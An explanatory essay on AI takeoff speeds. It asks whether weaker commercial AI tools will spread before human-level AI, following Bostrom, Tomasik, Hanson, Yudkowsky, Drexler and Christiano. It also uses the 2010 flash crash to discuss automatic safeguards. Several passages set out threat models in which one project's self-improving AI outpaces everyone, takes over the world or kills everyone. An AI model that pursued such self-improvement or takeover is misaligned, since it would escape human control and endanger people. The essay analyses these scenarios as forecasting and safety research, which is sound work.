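# Will AI tools spread through commerce before human-level AI arrives?

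## The argument and its steps

Human-level AI is a computer system that does nearly all intellectual work as well as a skilled person. People who study its likely effects disagree about whether weaker AI systems will be widely used before it arrives. If they are, companies, governments and the public will have AI tools of their own by then, and some years of practice with them. Otherwise, a single developer may have a system far more capable than anything anyone else has used.

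Takeoff is the usual name for the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. It can be gradual, with small steps over a long time, or abrupt, with large steps over a short time. The difference matters because, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, societies have no time for long deliberation or trial and error when change comes fast enough. AI tools already in use by then would ease that problem, because some of the errors would have happened earlier, with weaker systems.

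One argument for a gradual takeoff is that systems developed on the way to human-level AI are worth money, so developers will sell them and other people will use them. A system just short of human level would then add little, because people would already have something similar. The argument depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its makers to other users, which requires makers to release the technology and users to adopt it.

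### Bostrom's case and Tomasik's reply

The setting is a disagreement with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how long a human-level system would take to become radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff in his scheme lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a moderate or fast takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. His model is a ratio:

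rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to increase around the time the system reached human level, at first because more money and researchers would go into the project, and later because the system would do most of the work of improving itself.

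Tomasik (2014) defended a gradual takeoff in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He wrote the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent large-scale suffering. He wrote most of it before Bostrom's book came out and added a reply afterwards. He called the reply devil's advocacy and granted that Bostrom might be right. The reply summarizes Bostrom's case in six points.

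| Bostrom's point, as Tomasik paraphrases it | Tomasik's answer |
|---|---|
| One missing insight could bring dramatic progress. | There is little precedent. Neural networks came in stages, and even a groundbreaking advance might only halve error rates. |
| Past some threshold a system could absorb far more content, for example by reading the internet. | Weaker systems would have read it already, since companies turn even modest gains into large products. |
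| Money for hardware could multiply once a system reached human level. | Companies and militaries would already have invested massively in an almost-human system. The increase might be tenfold, perhaps fiftyfold. |
| More researchers would join, and work harder. | That rush would probably also come earlier, and newcomers would need years of experience. |
| The system's improvements to itself would overtake those of human engineers, and growth would turn exponential. | The world economy and computer hardware also feed on their own growth, without exploding. Weaker AI would be helping people by then. |
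| One project's concentrated effort could count for more than the outside world's larger but scattered effort. | That depends on how many people the leap requires. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson took 15 people about four years, on top of tools that millions had built. |

In his answer about self-improvement, Tomasik wrote that many intermediate steps towards general AI "will be commercially useful and thus should diffuse widely in the meanwhile". In support, he quoted HungryHobo, a user of the forum LessWrong, who wrote that if someone had a near-human AI, whatever its makers could program into it at the start to help it write software would probably already be "part of the suites of tools for helping normal human programmers".

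HungryHobo wrote in a thread called *Inverse relationship between belief in foom and years worked* ("foom" is slang for an abrupt takeoff). The thread discussed a chart comparing 16 people's views on takeoff with their years in the industry. A critic there fairly objected that such a small sample, chosen in an unexplained way, proves nothing. The remark about tools does not depend on the chart, because it is based on programmers' habit of applying new software to writing software almost before they apply it to anything else. A better way of analysing code therefore soon appears in their editors, languages and libraries.

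Another user replied that a human-level AI would combine human skill with a computer's enormous working memory, and could check every line of a program without tiring. The response in the thread was that by then people could hand such chores to narrower programs. That works for chores a programmer can separate from the rest of the job, but less well if the gain comes from having the skill and the memory in one system.

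Tomasik also gives the self-improvement story as a pair of equations. While people build AI, its intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c. Once AI systems design their successors, dI/dt = kI, and growth is exponential. If diffusion means that weaker systems already do part of the design work, though, growth speeds up before human-level AI exists, and the change from one equation to the other is gradual. The arrival of human-level AI is then less abrupt, but not necessarily slow, because the help from weaker systems also makes it come sooner.

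### The five steps

Tomasik's version takes up a few lines. Written out, it runs as follows.

1. Partial versions of general intelligence work.
2. They are worth money.
3. Developers sell what is worth money.
4. What developers sell spreads.
5. So when human-level AI arrives, its developers, and the society around them, already have tools nearly as good.

The products in the middle of this chain are intermediate tools: AI products weaker than human-level AI that are already useful enough to sell.

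For step 1, Tomasik argues that general intelligence does not require a full set of parts to be in place before anything works. Evolution has trouble producing systems that work only when complete, so human intelligence probably came about gradually. An AI with some parts missing could still be useful, with human labour and special-purpose programs filling the gaps until something more general replaced them. He compares this to software companies releasing a basic first version and improving it later.

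Bostrom makes points that support both sides. He wrote that most AI systems of his day were narrow, but that many contained components, such as planners and search algorithms, that might later serve a general one. He also warned that a complicated method may be the best one known only because nobody has found the simple one. Chess had seemed to demand general intelligence until a fairly simple algorithm played it well, and Copernicus replaced an astronomy that others had refined for over a thousand years. If there is a similarly simple method for general reasoning, the systems built before its discovery might be poor preparation for what follows.

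The same dispute appears in the comments on *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One commenter asked how a system could reach human level without having read most of the internet on the way, since reading is how it would have improved. Another suggested that the ability might appear suddenly, perhaps because weaker systems cannot read at all and the right algorithm fails completely until it works, but admitted that the jump itself would then need explaining. The sale of chatbots and programming assistants has since made it hard to deny that partial versions work and that people will pay for them, though it does not rule out a sudden jump in the final stage before human level.

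The argument depends on step 3 more than the step's plain wording suggests. Tomasik argues that competition pushes companies to rush even modest improvements to market, because these may be enough to win customers. He also borrows a point from the writer J. Storrs Hall, who thought that even an ambitious AI would do better to specialise and sell its services than to try to outgrow the whole world economy alone. But a company might earn more by keeping a tool for its own work than by selling it. The economist Robin Hanson, who expects tools to circulate, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts it, had argued over this possibility in 2008. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, later turned the early steps into a forecast that weaker AI would transform the economy first.

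Step 4 is best supported for programmers, because they write tools for themselves and HungryHobo's remark is only about them. A hospital or ministry has to buy the product, trust it and rearrange its work, and the remark doesn't imply that this will happen quickly.

Step 5 also assumes that similar tools help against whatever a human-level system might do. Tomasik's example is a narrow AI, expert in military planning, that advises people on how to respond to a hostile AI. He thinks it is a mistake to picture human-level AI in today's world, like a Tyrannosaurus rex in a modern city, because the world will have changed by then. He adds that weaker systems may cause global disruption first. But even if programming assistants were everywhere, few people could be using them to catch up with, or guard against, one particular project. This is why Bostrom's comparison of concentrated and scattered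 effort holds up against the argument better than his other points.

### The fallback, and who ends up with the tools

Tomasik wrote that governments might at some point take control of AI and keep the advances secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. Even if AI research "becomes nationalized and confidential", he argued, its developers should still have near-human tools that run at digital speed, and these should smooth the transition. He also expected a secret team to add abilities in small steps, because limited computing power would constrain it too.

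The fallback supports less than the main argument does, because step 5 contains two conclusions that people often treat as one: that the developers of human-level AI are equipped, and that everyone else is too.

Steps 3 and 4 hardly matter for the developers. A team that builds a near-human system can use it to study and check the next one, whether or not it sells a copy. Secrecy may still cut the team off from useful outside products and critics. Everyone else depends on every step. If a company withholds its tools or a government classifies them, outsiders have only what was released before then and whatever they can build themselves.

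A takeoff could therefore look gradual to people inside a laboratory and abrupt to everyone else. Tomasik comes close to this point when he suggests that the length of a takeoff may be the wrong question. He thinks it is more useful in practice to ask whether a handful of developers or society at large will have control. His fallback keeps the steps small but does nothing to spread control, and later proposals for a government-run AI project challenge it more than he did.

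He also partly concedes the argument from digital speed. He thinks an AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and its owner could copy it. He calls speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers, and answers only that slightly weaker AI systems might "fill some speed gaps" on people's behalf. That answer holds for people outside the project only if those weaker systems have spread.

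### Three lags

Whether the tools arrive in time is a matter of comparing delays. Three of them bear on different parts of the argument.

The release lag is the time from when a developer has a working model to when outsiders can use that model or an equivalent from the same developer. It tests step 3, that developers sell what is worth money. If the lag is long, the developer has the tool long before its customers do.

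The adoption lag is the time from when a tool goes on sale to when most of its potential users rely on it. Measuring it tests step 4, the claim that the tools developers sell will spread.

The follower lag is the time it takes a rival to match the leading model. It tests whether step 5 holds for developers in general, since a long lag would leave only the leader with such a model. It also measures how long buyers would have to wait for the rival's model if the leader refused to sell, and waiting would give them a way around step 3.

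Let T be the time between the first working version of an intermediate tool and the arrival of human-level AI. Most outsiders will be relying on the tool by then if

release lag + adoption lag < T

and, where the leader never sells, if

follower lag + the rival's release lag + adoption lag < T.

Suppose, using invented figures, that T is 24 months, both companies' release lags are 3 months, the follower lag is 8 months and the adoption lag is 36 months. Customers can buy the leader's tool 21 months before human-level AI arrives. If the leader doesn't sell it, they can buy the rival's version 13 months before. In both cases, most potential users still don't rely on the tool when human-level AI arrives, although the leader has had it for two years by then.

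So how much an adoption lag matters depends on the time between near-human and human-level AI. A six-month lag is trivial if that gap is a decade, but decisive if it is a few weeks. The gap may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research, while the adoption lag depends on budgets, training and habit, which won't necessarily speed up too.

### The flash crash of 2010

Tomasik cites the "flash crash" on American markets on 6 May 2010, an example from Bostrom's book, as a case of tools responding to a danger too fast for people to handle. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund group started a program to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program adjusted its selling rate to how easily the market seemed to be absorbing sales. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly to one another. Trading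 volume rose, the selling program treated this as a sign of a healthy market and sold faster, and prices fell. Some of the high-frequency traders then withdrew, leaving even fewer buyers.

At 2:45:28 an automatic circuit breaker at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders the chance to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices steadied and began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

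The episode establishes Tomasik's narrow point that an automatic safeguard can stop a process that moves too fast for people to follow. But the breaker was a fixed rule, and it worked because the exchange had foreseen this kind of failure, had installed the rule beforehand and had the power to halt its own market. None of the programs was trying to get around it. Bostrom calls his account of the crash a digression, since the programs were not particularly intelligent and the threat was fundamentally different from the one his book is about. He concludes that safety mechanisms have to be in place in advance and run automatically. This is a weaker claim than saying that commerce will put them in place.

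The safeguard's reach was also limited. The official inquiry, the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, treats the trouble in the E-Mini and in individual stocks as separate crises. The stock crisis began at about the time the circuit breaker was ending the one in the E-Mini. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. People at the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, covering 5.5 million shares, made at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 level, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news set off the next fall.

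The crash also shows a gap in step 3. High-frequency trading had spread because it made money for the firms that used it, and by Bostrom's account it made up more than half of the trade in American shares. A uniform safeguard for individual stocks had no similar commercial incentive, and it came from the regulator. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the regulator approved a rule the month after the crash requiring every American exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

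## A company that keeps its tools to itself: the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate of 2008

High-frequency traders earned money by using their programs rather than selling them. If the makers of an advanced AI could do the same on a far larger scale, step 3 (that developers sell what is worth money) would fail where the argument needs it. Robin Hanson described such a company in November 2008, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might improve itself very fast inside a single project, and Hanson doubted it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

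### UberTool

Hanson's opening post, "Fund UberTool?", begins with companies that make tools and use other tools to do so. Hanson says one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. For example, chip-design software aids computer chips, and faster chips aid chip-design software. This is an aiding cycle, a chain of aid that leads back to the first tool. When the chain is short and its links are strong, its tools can improve one another quickly for a while, but such bursts usually end soon. Hanson counted at most three such bursts in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

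A burst of improvement dies down if each gain leads to a smaller one, and keeps going if each leads to a larger one. Suppose a company makes a tool 10% better, and each trip around the cycle brings a further gain half as large as the last. The gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the tool ends up a little over 20% better. If each gain is instead a fifth larger than the last, the gains are 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on, and the tool keeps improving until something weakens the cycle.

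Hanson's imaginary firm, UberTool Corp, believes it has found tools of the second sort. It plans to spend millions on a burst of work in which the tools are used to improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

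Hanson then asks the reader to judge this plan as a venture capitalist. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, so the investor has to decide what would count as evidence of that chance. An aiding cycle is poor evidence, since toolmakers everywhere work in such cycles and almost none changes the world's growth rate. Yudkowsky commented that the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in the plan would not talk that way. Neither of them would have backed an ordinary tool company with this plan, but they disagreed about whether an AI project would be that kind of company.

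### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer, had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people improve the tools further, and he then led a skilled team on the project for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested his team might take over the world, but Engelbart had an early lead in the most powerful invention of his century and a plan for compounding that lead.

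Engelbart's team gained little from its lead. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson (2008), in *Friendly Teams*, observed that the tools did not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. One of the team's own predictions supports his argument. The team expected people to type on a one-handed keyboard by pressing several keys at once, but the public adopted the mouse and kept the ordinary keyboard.

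Yudkowsky read the case differently, arguing that the mouse made people more productive but did little to help them produce further gains in productivity. Engelbart's cycle was the first kind illustrated by the invented numbers above, in which each gain is smaller than the last, because the tools didn't improve the brains that designed them. On this reading, Engelbart's failure is a reason to doubt human toolmakers with a clever plan, but it is a reason to doubt an AI project only if the AI would be held back in the same way.

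Engelbart's laboratory is also a single case, and it ended when its funding ran out. Engelbart (2002) was still arguing in a keynote address that people judged investments in innovation by short-sighted criteria and ought to pay for the capacity to improve. A better-funded laboratory might have got further. But the aiding cycle he had seen in computing did turn out to be strong, and it ran through a whole industry. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, and the firms involved buy much of what they need from one another.

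### Why Hanson expects trade to win

In another of the 2008 posts, Hanson listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be narrow if firms need one another's products, if information leaks, and if shared standards help rivals use what leaks. He thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier innovations because information leaked much more easily by then.

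He applied the same reasoning to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. He found it plausible that machines would one day do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he could not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to overpowering everyone. He argued that brains and software both work by combining many modules, and that a system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good ones. A project as large as those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could not improve that many by itself.

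Hanson also pointed to a graph in Bostrom's book on which the AI's ability climbs past two flat lines, one for a person with present-day tools and the other for all of humanity. He took the flatness to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools barely improve while it grows. This assumption conflicts with the argument from diffusion. If better software makes it easier to write more software, it should help programmers outside the project nearly as much as those inside. Isolation may stop others from building on the project's work, but it also deprives the project of revenue that would pay for more work.

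*A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes by the funder Open Philanthropy, adds a historical version of his argument. Early humans gained a decisive advantage because other species could neither copy what they did nor trade with them. For most of human history, however, other groups could fairly quickly copy an advance or trade with the people who had made it. Europe led in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed to trade with people who were still better at other things, and its innovations spread. Hanson therefore thinks an abrupt takeoff by one AI requires an AI that can reach its goals without trading with anyone. In 2008 he granted that small teams had sometimes suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he could recall no case that came from tools improving one another.

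J. Storrs Hall reaches the same conclusion from the AI's side, arguing that an AI would do better to specialise and sell. A new AI that tried to produce everything it needed would have to rival all the world's chip factories, power stations and software companies. This is ordinary comparative advantage, in which even a producer that is better than everyone at everything gains by concentrating on some tasks and trading for others.

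However, this kind of trade does not necessarily spread the tools. An AI company could sell legal advice or drug designs and keep the system that produced them. It could also buy its rivals' software and read their published research while selling nothing important of its own. UberTool would then lose only sales revenue and customers' reports of faults, and rich investors could replace the revenue. Hanson's case is strong against a project that isolates itself, but weaker against one that buys and learns from others while sharing little.

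Hanson's own example also raises a difficulty for his premise about many small parts. He thinks that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that the difference mattered because it let people pass on what they had learned. A modest change in one ability was therefore enough to put one species far ahead of its rivals. Hanson can reply that the advantage built up over many generations in large communities. That defends his claim about accumulation but leaves open how quickly a community of AI systems would build up the same advantage.

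### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky had explained earlier in 2008 why he thought AI would break the pattern. He separates the things a process improves from the process that improves them. Natural selection produced the cat's immensely complex anatomy, but that anatomy did not change how natural selection works. Only a few events, such as the origin of cells and of sexual recombination, changed the process itself. Likewise, people have gone from farming to physics with the same brain structures as the first farmers. Yudkowsky calls the part that stays the same a protected meta level. Progress still accelerates, because one discovery leads to others, but whatever makes the discoveries keeps working at much the same rate.

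An AI that understood its own source code well enough to rewrite it would have no such protected level. Each improvement would go into the system that makes the next one. In Hanson's terms, the aiding cycle would have a single member that aids itself, with no supplier or customer through whom the gains could spread to others. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI below some threshold could no more improve itself than a chimpanzee could redesign its own brain, and that past economic growth would be no guide to what happened above it.

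Yudkowsky had two further reasons to doubt that trade would keep others level. First, the parts of an AI may not be tradeable. He accepted all the factors on Hanson's list and added one he called structure variance, meaning that the more the competitors' designs differ, the further apart their results will be. Such differences may also work against shared standards. A skill that one AI has learned might be useless inside another design, so rivals couldn't use it even if they could buy it. Second, a few insights may matter more than a lot of accumulated detail. He pointed out that evolution's great steps, such as separating the storage of information from the moving machinery, are the kind of idea a good programmer has in the first ten minutes of thinking about a system. If so, a small group with the right idea might overtake a large community that is still refining the wrong one.

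Hanson answered that this was a new and untested theory, and he checked it against history. If Yudkowsky was right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than anything since, and writing and science should have had the next largest effects. But the changes in growth rate that came with humans, farming and industry look similar in size. Writing arrived at about the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for crops. A scientific way of thinking had appeared in many places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large enough.

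He also noticed that Yudkowsky's theory, as it then stood, was about the overall rate of growth and didn't cover how unequal the results would be. Fast growth need not produce unequal results, since a whole industry might enter a period of very fast improvement together.

The premise that self-improvement keeps producing gains is also uncertain. Yudkowsky answered the objection that each gain might take exponentially more effort than the last by noting that evolution had produced humans under roughly constant pressure, without each step taking exponentially longer. But that evidence comes from one lineage, which people single out because it succeeded, and he himself said that such analogies were good at best for qualitative predictions. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reviewed fifty years of attempts to build a program that could go on learning and improving. Even AM and Eurisko, which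 came closest, eventually stalled. Hall accepted that these programs were limited in this way, but not that every possible program must be.

His reason weakens Hanson's position. Hall argued that one person's capacity to learn is limited but the scientific community's seems to have no upper limit, so it is the community that improves itself. Anyone who could build a machine of human-level intelligence could also build one that emulates the scientific community. The large community that Engelbart lacked might then consist of copies of an AI inside one company. Hanson had conceded something close to this by 2016, when he told Open Philanthropy that a large, varied community of AIs might advance faster through something like cultural evolution. A single company might struggle to achieve that variety, though. Thousands of copies of one system may make the same mistakes, and they are a poor substitute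 for customers with different needs.

### Drexler's services

In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute, offered a different picture, which he called comprehensive AI services. Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly argued about one AI improving itself, and Drexler thought this was the wrong place to look for recursive improvement. AI research consists of tasks such as designing a model, preparing data, running tests and comparing results. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, using separate systems that each do a limited job. Better systems speed up the research, which then produces still better systems. It can also produce a service that develops new services, so the collection of services can grow to cover any task people want done.

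In this model, improvement can become very fast without any agent that rewrites itself. AI tools help build better tools throughout the research process, while people choose the goals. Strongly self-modifying agents may still appear, but only after the services are good enough to build them, and by then the world will already have comparable abilities in other forms. This is the argument from diffusion with more detail about the intermediate tools. It also avoids Yudkowsky's objection about parts that don't fit together, because the systems exchange the products of tasks, such as test results or pieces of code.

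The main objection is that one general agent may be better than a collection of services. With separate services, someone has to divide a large job into parts, pass information between them and notice when the plan has stopped making sense. A system that handles the entire job can adapt as it goes, and what it learns on one task may help it with another. If so, customers would pay for the agent, and companies would build it as soon as they could. Drexler can answer that businesses often prefer limited products they can test and understand, but they might still choose the agent if it were much cheaper or faster.

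Drexler's model also describes what kinds of AI exist, not who has them. A single company could own every service in the research cycle. That company would be UberTool, yet it would fit Drexler's description in full, with no self-rewriting agent.

### The premises after general-purpose models

By the 2020s, companies were selling single models that could translate, write programs, answer legal questions and hold a conversation. These models count against Hanson's expectation that most of the value would lie in many specialised tools. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed him in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and reported that he still saw "having many not-fully-general tools" as the key to intelligence. He may still be right that intelligence contains a vast amount of detail, but developers did not have to write that detail module by module, because a training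 procedure extracted it from data. Open Philanthropy had raised almost this possibility with him in 2016, suggesting that a few learning methods might produce a very complicated system. He answered that the brain's many different modules made it unlikely that a few more innovations would be enough.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about an earlier example, AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, and became stronger. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that this favoured his side, because a fairly simple design had made a great body of human Go knowledge unnecessary. Hanson told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a "lump", a larger jump than smooth progress would produce, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He said that examples of big innovations that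 greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Go was a limited test, with fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games. General-purpose models are better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about a few insights, because the same basic method works across many kinds of task.

But a large insight can still spread quickly. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of these models, in 2017, and other companies built their own versions. Information leaked much as Hanson said it would, and rivals could apply one another's ideas because their designs were similar, which means that what Yudkowsky called structure variance was low. He was partly right about tradeable parts, because an engineer usually can't cut a skill out of one company's model and insert it into another's. But this limits the spread less than he expected, since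 customers can pay to use the whole model, and rivals can copy the method or train their own systems on the model's answers.

Self-rewriting has a more ambiguous record. AI systems now help to write the programs and run the experiments that lead to their successors, so some of each gain comes back to the developer. But this happens within a company's research, where new models come from long training runs on large amounts of hardware. That is closer to Drexler's account than to an AI editing its own source code on a single computer. The need for hardware also supports Hanson, who argued in 2014 that most progress in software waits for cheaper computing, and it makes a small, isolated project less likely to overtake the world. But the companies that can afford the hardware are much larger than the team he was arguing against, which had a tiny share of the world's resources.

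Hanson still doubted an abrupt takeoff in 2023. In the podcast episode *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he argued that history justifies a very low starting probability for one, and that firms are already a kind of superintelligence that improves only slowly. But a firm consists largely of people, whom it cannot copy or speed up, so the comparison weakens as AI takes over more of the firm's research. The same change could weaken a company's reason to sell its best model. That reason is strong while the company depends on customers to pay for its next training run, but weaker if the model becomes worth more in the company's own laboratory than customers would pay for it.

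## A forecast that weaker AI will transform the economy first: Christiano in 2018

Hanson argued against UberTool by pointing to how firms trade with and learn from one another. Paul Christiano also expected a gradual takeoff, but his argument was shorter, and he disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody builds it first. He added that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would also be very valuable, and would affect economic growth and military strength nearly as much. He therefore expected AI that makes the world's output grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive before AI that can double it in a year. He thought the gap would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

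Christiano thought this kind of argument had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argued that if a developer could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would almost certainly have had good reason to raise half as much and train an AI that could only transform it. The weaker AI would earn enormous profits during those six months.

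Christiano's forecast is bolder than Tomasik's. Tomasik's argument needed people to have useful tools by the time human-level AI arrives, whereas Christiano predicted that such tools would already have changed the whole economy. But Christiano's argument doesn't settle who will have the tools, because world output would rise whether a company earned its six months of profits by selling the AI or by following UberTool's plan and using the AI itself to enter other industries.

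### The output-doubling test

Christiano made the forecast testable by predicting "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as a doubling over eight years before a doubling over two. "Complete" means that the four years must end before the single year begins. Otherwise any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass, because the four years including that year would also contain at least a doubling.

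An economy that doubles in n years grows at an average yearly rate of 2^(1/n) − 1, which is 9% for a doubling in eight years, 19% for four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. Scott Alexander's blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) put the world economy's doubling time at about 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year. In 2021, Christiano roughly estimated growth since 2010 at 3% to 4% a year. The four-year doubling therefore requires growth five to seven times as fast as usual.

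Christiano called this a slow takeoff, although it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. It could still feel very fast to people living through it. A calculation in the online discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. In this example, people produce 100 units every year while AI's output triples annually.

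| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles in a single year between years 4 and 5. In the four years before that, it almost doubles, from 101.2 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling. This takeoff therefore passes Christiano's test, though growth was a normal 2% only four years before it reached 100%. If AI's output quadruples each year instead, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only 50 units. World output has then risen by about half in the previous four years, or by two-thirds if human output grows at 3% a year, so the takeoff fails the test. In this simple model, the dividing line between passing and failing is AI output growth of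 a little over threefold a year.

### Precursors that produce nothing

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's 2018 essay line by line in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. They disagreed more about what weaker versions of AI could do than about whether those versions would exist (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some earlier version, but he argued that in several cases a precursor with most of the technology had almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago reached a self-sustaining chain reaction, the pile had almost reached it, yet earlier experiments with nuclear systems had produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth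 as many transactions.

The nuclear example appeals to Yudkowsky because a small change can decide whether a chain reaction dies out or grows. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, 1,000 neutrons become 1,000 × k^n after n generations. After 10,000 generations, fewer than one is left if k is 0.999, but there are about 22 million if k is 1.001. He thought AI self-improvement might have a similar threshold, in which case a mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or an hour, before a great one.

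Christiano replied, much as Drexler had argued, that AI would help researchers long before it could do the work alone. At some point it would make the whole field progress twice as fast, even with the delays that people cause. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three. He estimated that around the time AI's contribution overtook the human one, AI would need about a year, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful.

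Alexander found this more convincing than the nuclear comparison. Neutrons disappear if nothing replaces them, but an AI system that fails to improve itself does not get worse. He also thought a programming assistant was already part of the process Christiano described, so anyone who predicts a later, sudden jump needs specific evidence for it.

But a smooth process can still be short. Christiano mentioned doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, the whole series would take 24 months. Some limit would stop the sequence before then, but outsiders might have only a year or two between the first obvious speed-up and systems far more capable than any they owned.

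### The last step

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden last step was that people have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees, even though their brains are similar. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build technology, so a few simple changes could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. AI developers, he argued, do select their systems for usefulness, and would make any such change as soon as they found it. Yudkowsky replied that the case still proves that a fairly small change to a brain can produce a mind that works across a huge range of new tasks, whether or not anybody was aiming for one.

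I think neither man's use of the example can carry a forecast by itself.

The example shows that a large jump can happen, but developers who constantly look for useful abilities may find them in smaller steps than evolution did.

Yudkowsky also used evolution to argue that investors might back the wrong line of research. In his analogy, a company that bred fast cheetahs would have had no reason, for millions of years, to copy human ancestors, whose growing intelligence did not make them fast runners. By the time people could build cars, it would have been too late for the company to compete. Similarly, companies might invest heavily in profitable robots while the approach that leads to general intelligence earns little. In their follow-up conversation later in 2021, Christiano replied that the analogy leaves out the designers. He argued that long before a general AI was the best robot, it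 could help people design robots and, above all, better AI. That would make it valuable enough to attract huge investment years before it could take over the world.

The disagreement was therefore partly about investors. Christiano expected people to crowd into any field worth a lot of money, so that no small group could find a large improvement that everyone else had missed. Yudkowsky thought this described a few industries, such as chip-making, better than the history of technology. The Wright brothers, for example, succeeded with a small project while other people spent far more on other ways to travel. Rob Bensinger made a related point in a later conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said it is a fact about the physical world whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason about science as well as a person without vast computing power, and he asked what the small effect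 of most past innovations had to do with it. The record of past innovations can't rule out such an algorithm, but it gives some idea of how rarely people find one.

### Regulation and slow adoption

Useful precursors might not affect output if the law keeps people from using them. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came from the years needed to get permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. A company might be able to build a true self-driving car well before regulators allowed it on the road, and perfect machine translation would not give anyone the right to work abroad. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, in which case the output figures would give no warning.

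Christiano accepted that some places might refuse to build things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He saw room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He added that wide adoption didn't have to involve many people. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and similar companies might grow to 10% or 20%.

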